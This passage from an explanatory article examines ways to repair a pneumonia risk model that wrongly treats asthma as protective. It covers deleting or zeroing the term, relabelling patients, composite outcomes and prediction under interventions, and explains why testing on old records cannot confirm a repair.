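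Such a trial would not have to be very large. If 70% of reviewers caught the reversed factor and 40% caught the understated one, a standard calculation shows that about 42 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be nearly four times as large as the total number of people Kaur and colleagues observed, but less than a fifth the size of either group in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

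## Repairing the model after a misleading factor is found

Repairs to a pneumonia model that treats asthma as protective range from deleting the asthma column from the data to estimating each patient's risk under a specified treatment. The simplest repairs need no new data, but they assume that an asthmatic patient's risk is close to that of a similar patient without asthma. The most ambitious need treatment records, and they assume that those records show why doctors chose each treatment.

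The first invented example shows how much the results can differ. On a ward, 20% of asthmatic patients and 12% of the others would die without intensive care, which lowers the recorded death rates to 7.4% and 10.6%. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and asthma is the model's only input.

| Repair | Prediction with asthma | Prediction without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| Delete the input, or set its term to zero | 10.3% | 10.3% |
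| Reverse the sign of the asthma effect | 15% | 10.6% |
| Drop asthmatic patients from the training data | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Relabel all asthmatic patients as deaths | 100% | 10.6% |
| Predict death or intensive care | 92% | 30% |
| Estimate risk under ward care | 20% | 12% |

Only the last row gives the risk of death under one stated treatment, but that treatment is care on a hospital ward rather than at home.

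### Deleting the input

Deleting asthma works in the table because the model has no other input. A real model has proxies for asthma, such as wheezing. In an earlier example, 80 of 100 asthmatic patients wheezed, as did 120 of 900 others, and the model subtracted 0.3 from the log odds of death for asthma and nothing for wheezing. Wheezing patients die slightly less often than their other findings suggest, because 40% of them have asthma, compared with 2.5% of patients who don't wheeze. If developers delete asthma and retrain the model, it therefore gives wheezing a term of about −0.11.

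The new model's predictions are still about 0.075 lower on average for asthmatic patients than for the others, a quarter of the original effect. It also lowers the predicted risk for the 120 patients who wheeze but don't have asthma and never received the extra care. With several proxies for asthma, as in the Pittsburgh data, the model could reproduce more than a quarter of the effect.

Lasko and colleagues, who are concerned with models that fail when moved to another hospital, doubt that deleting misleading inputs can work as a general policy. They argue that local practice affects nearly everything in a medical record, so deleting every affected input would leave little to predict with. They would split the model into two parts. The first would be retrained at each hospital to infer the patient's actual condition from the local records. The second would predict the outcome from that condition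 and be shared by all hospitals.

One model reads scans of the retina and recommends referrals. Its error rate rose from 5.5% to 46% on a different type of scanner, then fell to 3% after its developers retrained only the part that identifies the layers of tissue. This repair worked well for a difference in how hospitals observe illness, but it would not by itself fix the asthma term, because treatment changed who died as well as what the hospital recorded.

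### Setting the term to zero

Developers of an additive model can leave asthma in during training and remove its effect afterwards. The wheezing term is then less likely to pick up the asthma effect, although correlated inputs may still share it. Caruana and colleagues explain that removing a term's graph does not shift the model's predictions up or down overall, because each graph averages zero.

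*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets people make such edits by hand. It displays each shape function in a web browser, where users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, move it up or down, or set it to zero. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients or for a chosen group. It also keeps a history of edits so that users can explain and undo them.

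The team used it on a model of the Pittsburgh pneumonia data that had an AUC of 0.853. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They removed the effect of the asthma term, so an asthmatic patient gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an average risk for asthmatic patients, but the patients' other findings still affect their predictions.

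Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk, and they say further experiments must show whether the term needs more adjustment. The edit is conservative in that it changes the model as little as possible. A doctor who wanted to be cautious with patients would probably go further. The same team did this in a model of sepsis in children, raising the predicted risk at very low blood pressures because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases.

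Lasko and colleagues object that such edits patch a model built to answer a different question. The best reply is that an edited model can lead to the right decision even if the risk it predicts is wrong. If a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home all the asthmatic patients using the unedited model in the table. The edit raises their predicted risk to 10.3%, so the hospital would keep them.

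But the edit doesn't protect every asthmatic patient. In the example, asthma multiplies the odds of death on a ward by about 1.8. Suppose the same holds for patients with milder illness, and an asthmatic patient's other findings give a risk of 5%. The edited model predicts 5% and the hospital sends the patient home, although the risk on a ward would be nearly 9%. Editing the term is still safer than leaving it alone, but a hospital could also decide not to use the model for asthmatic patients. Neither choice helps with misleading factors that nobody has noticed.

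### Choosing a new value by judgement

Caruana and colleagues also suggest that experts could redraw the asthma graph so that asthma raises the risk, but it is hard to decide by how much. Reversing the sign of the learned value is not justified, because that value is the difference between the danger of asthma and the benefit of extra care. In the table, reversing the sign gives 15%, which is closer to 20% than the other simple edits come, but only by luck. In the Pittsburgh model, where asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, reversing the sign would raise them by 25%. More effective care would have made the learned term more negative, so reversing its sign would have given asthma a higher risk even though asthma itself was no more dangerous.

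An expert therefore needs evidence from outside the model, and experts may disagree about what to do with it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment. In that model, an applicant's score rose as debt increased from 0% to 3% of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. Another participant wouldn't have changed it without asking a finance expert. One of the seven worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

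The sepsis model has a further problem, because its outcome label recorded whether a child received treatment for sepsis. The model therefore predicted what doctors did. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever drugs worked, which delayed any sepsis treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. That is a sensible precaution, but the edited model no longer predicts exactly what doctors did, and nobody has shown that it predicts which children have sepsis.

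Developers can also undo an edit by accident. If they raise the asthma term and then recalibrate the model on the old records, recalibration lowers the baseline to restore the old average risk, so every patient without asthma gets a lower prediction than before.

### Dropping or relabelling the affected patients

Two other repairs change the training data, so they also work for neural networks, which have no asthma term to edit. The first is to retrain without asthmatic patients. The model then cannot use wheezing as a proxy for asthma, because the remaining patients who wheeze do so for other reasons. Removing the patients is therefore a better repair than deleting the asthma input, provided that the records identify them. The Pittsburgh records do so only in part.

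The retrained model has no information about asthmatic patients. If doctors use it for them anyway, it treats them as patients without asthma, so the result is much the same as setting the asthma term to zero. Otherwise, doctors would have to assess these patients without the model.

The second repair is to change the labels, recording every asthmatic patient as a death to reflect the intensive care they received. The model then predicts a very high risk for asthmatic patients, and a hospital that followed it would admit them all. But Caruana and colleagues point out that this confounds care with death. The prediction is no longer a probability of dying and can't help a doctor tell a mildly ill asthmatic patient from a severely ill one. In the invented example, the apparent death rate among all patients would also rise from about 10% to 20%.

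### A broader outcome

A less crude way to count care as a bad sign is to predict a composite outcome, which occurs if any of several events happens. Cooper and colleagues in Pittsburgh did this in a 2005 paper, using records from the PORT study. The study enrolled 2,287 patients at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax between 1991 and 1994, including people treated at home. The inputs included asthma, wheezing, recent steroid use and any admission to intensive care for asthma in the past year.

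The team predicted a *dire outcome*, which it defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or a first admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. Of the 686 patients in the test set, 79 had a dire outcome, and 45 of them survived.

With this outcome, a patient whom intensive care rescues from respiratory failure is no longer counted as a good result. If asthmatic patients often reached that point and survived, the model would learn that asthma is dangerous. Counting intensive care only when it is given for certain reasons also helps, because it excludes precautionary admissions. The table counts any intensive care, so the 92% mostly reflects the doctors' habits.

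The composite outcome doesn't correct for treatment that works early. Suppose a doctor gives an asthmatic patient steroids on the first day, and the patient never gets worse. No dire outcome occurs, so the model learns that asthma is safe, just as it would if the outcome were death alone. The more promptly doctors treat asthmatic patients, the less this repair achieves. The composite also weights all its events equally, so a pulmonary embolism from which the patient recovers counts as much as death.

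Including outpatients is a more important improvement, because their records show what happened to people who did go home. In the test set, doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of them had dire outcomes. The team's best neural network would have sent 394 patients home, and five of those also had dire outcomes. On these figures the network looks slightly safer than the doctors, but 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues assume that those 132 would have had the same outcomes at home, though they acknowledge that nobody knows.

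By the paper's figures, three of those 132 patients (2.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with two of the 262 (0.8%) whom both the network and the doctors considered safe at home. The numbers are too small to prove a difference. But an asthma-like error would matter most for the 132 patients, because the network rated them as safe and their doctors had put them in hospital. The paper doesn't report how many of them had asthma.

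Cooper and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that the network was used to select only patients at very low predicted risk for home care, and that its predictions were based on many findings. The low predicted risk is a weak defence, since effective hospital care can make a risk look low. They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is good evidence about doctors who can overrule a model. The team's estimate that hospitals could save about $1.5 billion a year depends on the same assumption, and they call for an experimental study before anyone relies on their results.

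During training, the network also learned to predict related facts, including whether the patient was treated in hospital, the length of the stay and its cost. This helped it estimate how ill patients were, and doctors would not have to enter these facts to use it. The network's output was still the risk under usual care.

### Estimating risk under a stated treatment

The remaining repair is to change the question that the model answers. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, define the target as

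R^a(τ | X) = Pr(T^a < τ | X)

X stands for the facts known when the doctor makes the prediction, *a* is a treatment strategy, and T^a is the time when the event would happen if the patient followed that strategy. The formula gives the chance that the event would happen before time τ. For pneumonia, *a* might be "ward care, without intensive care" and τ might be 30 days.

To estimate patients' risk under a particular treatment strategy, researchers first choose the strategy and when it starts. They follow each patient in the records from that point and stop following the patient if treatment departs from the strategy. The patients who remain are not typical, because doctors had reasons for treating them as they did, so the researchers weight each one by 1 divided by the probability that such a patient would stay on the strategy. They then fit the prediction model to the weighted patients.

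Suppose that 1,000 asthmatic patients include 500 mild and 500 severe cases, and that doctors keep 60% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones on a ward:

| Severity | Patients | Kept on a ward | Deaths on the ward | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 300 | 15 | 1.67 | 25 |
| Severe | 500 | 100 | 35 | 5 | 175 |

Of the 400 patients on the ward, 50 die, or 12.5%. After weighting, the 400 represent all 1,000 patients, and the estimated risk is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. This is the correct risk under ward care because severe cases again make up half of the total.

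The result depends on having measured severity. If the records did not include it, all 400 patients would get the same weight of 2.5 and the estimate would stay at 12.5%. Doctors must also have kept some patients of every kind on the ward, a condition called positivity or overlap. If they had sent every severe case to intensive care, no weight could make the mild cases represent the severe ones.

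Researchers must also measure severity before the treatment it influences. If early intensive care stops some patients from getting worse, and the database records their condition on the second day, severe cases will look mild and get the wrong weights. Treatment can also change later, for example when a patient's breathing fails on day three. Keogh and van Geloven handle this by updating the weights over time from each patient's history so far. The model used to calculate the weights must be correct too, and "ward care" must mean the same thing in the records as in the prediction.

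A doctor using the finished model needs to enter only X. The other measurements and the treatment records are needed to build and test the model.

Another approach is to fix the size of the treatment effect in advance and fit the rest of the model around it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* does this, and recommends testing the model against effects that are 10% or 20% smaller or larger. In the first invented example, intensive care lowers the risk of death by 14 percentage points for the 90% of asthmatic patients who receive it. Adding that benefit back to the observed 7.4% gives a 20% risk without intensive care. If the true benefit were 20% smaller or larger, that risk would be 17.5% or 22.5%. Both figures are more than twice what the original model predicts, so even a rough estimate of the benefit would be enough to rule out sending these patients home.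 However, a trustworthy estimate for asthmatic patients with pneumonia is difficult to find.

These steps are still needed with newer models of whole patient records. *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients* (2026) uses a model that predicts the risk of dialysis after a sudden loss of kidney function. To estimate a drug's effect, the researchers add or remove the drug in each patient's record, leave everything else unchanged, and average the difference in predicted risk. This average shows how the model's predictions change when the drug is in the record. It measures the drug's effect on patients only if the rest of the record accounts for the doctors' reasons for prescribing it.

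### Why old records cannot confirm a repair

Developers usually test a change to a model on held-out patients, but with this fault the unrepaired model scores better on that test. In the invented example, the original model has an AUC of 0.516 on the old records, barely better than guessing. A model with the correct risks under ward care, 20% for asthmatic patients and 12% for the others, has an AUC of 0.484 because the asthmatic patients in those records died less often. It also looks badly calibrated, since it predicts 200 deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients and the records show 74.

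A small loss of accuracy isn't reassuring either, because it mostly reflects how few patients the edit affected. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell steeply above the age of 100, and Wang and colleagues raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. Two survivors among them moved into the high-risk class, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on old data as secondary and say that an edited model needs testing in its intended use. They planned to do this with the sepsis model in a large hospital.

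Testing predictions of untreated risk only on patients who went untreated, as a 2018 paper on treatment drop-in did, can give misleading results. In simulations by Keogh and van Geloven, this check made a correct model look poorly calibrated and no better than giving everyone the average risk. It also wrongly suggested that a model that overestimated everyone's risk was better than using the average.

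Their own test applies the censoring and weighting described above to a new set of patients, and it gave the right answer in both cases. But it depends on the same assumptions as the model. When the researchers deliberately violated those assumptions, the weighted test was also biased, though less than the simple check in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They also applied it to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the weighted outcomes. The model ranked patients' risk without a transplant fairly well, scoring 0.749 on a scale similar to AUC, but its ranking of their risk with a transplant was hardly better than chance (0.561). A surgeon could therefore trust the first ranking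 more than the second.

Such tests are still uncommon. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies of predictions under interventions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026), which simulates the course of covid admissions, leaves out changes in treatment because of unsolved problems with the method. It notes that researchers have no widely accepted framework for evaluating such simulations.

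The most direct evidence for the asthma term would come from asthmatic patients treated at home. The PORT study included outpatients, but probably too few with asthma. If 3.4% of its patients had asthma, as in the Spanish-led cohort of Terraneo and colleagues, about ten of the 280 home-treated patients in the test set would have had it. A useful study would have to combine outpatient records from many hospitals.

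A trial could randomise asthmatic patients to home or hospital care when doctors consider them fit for either. This would measure the risk at home, but only for milder cases. Another trial could assign some hospitals to use the repaired model and others to continue as before. That would test whether the model helps patients, but not whether its asthma term is right.

A change in care policy could also test the models and, unlike another sample of old records, could prove either one wrong. If a hospital runs short of intensive care beds and starts to treat more asthmatic patients on ordinary wards, their death rate should move from the original model's 7.4% towards the repaired model's 20%. Researchers would have to check that the patients were as ill as before and that ward care had not otherwise changed.
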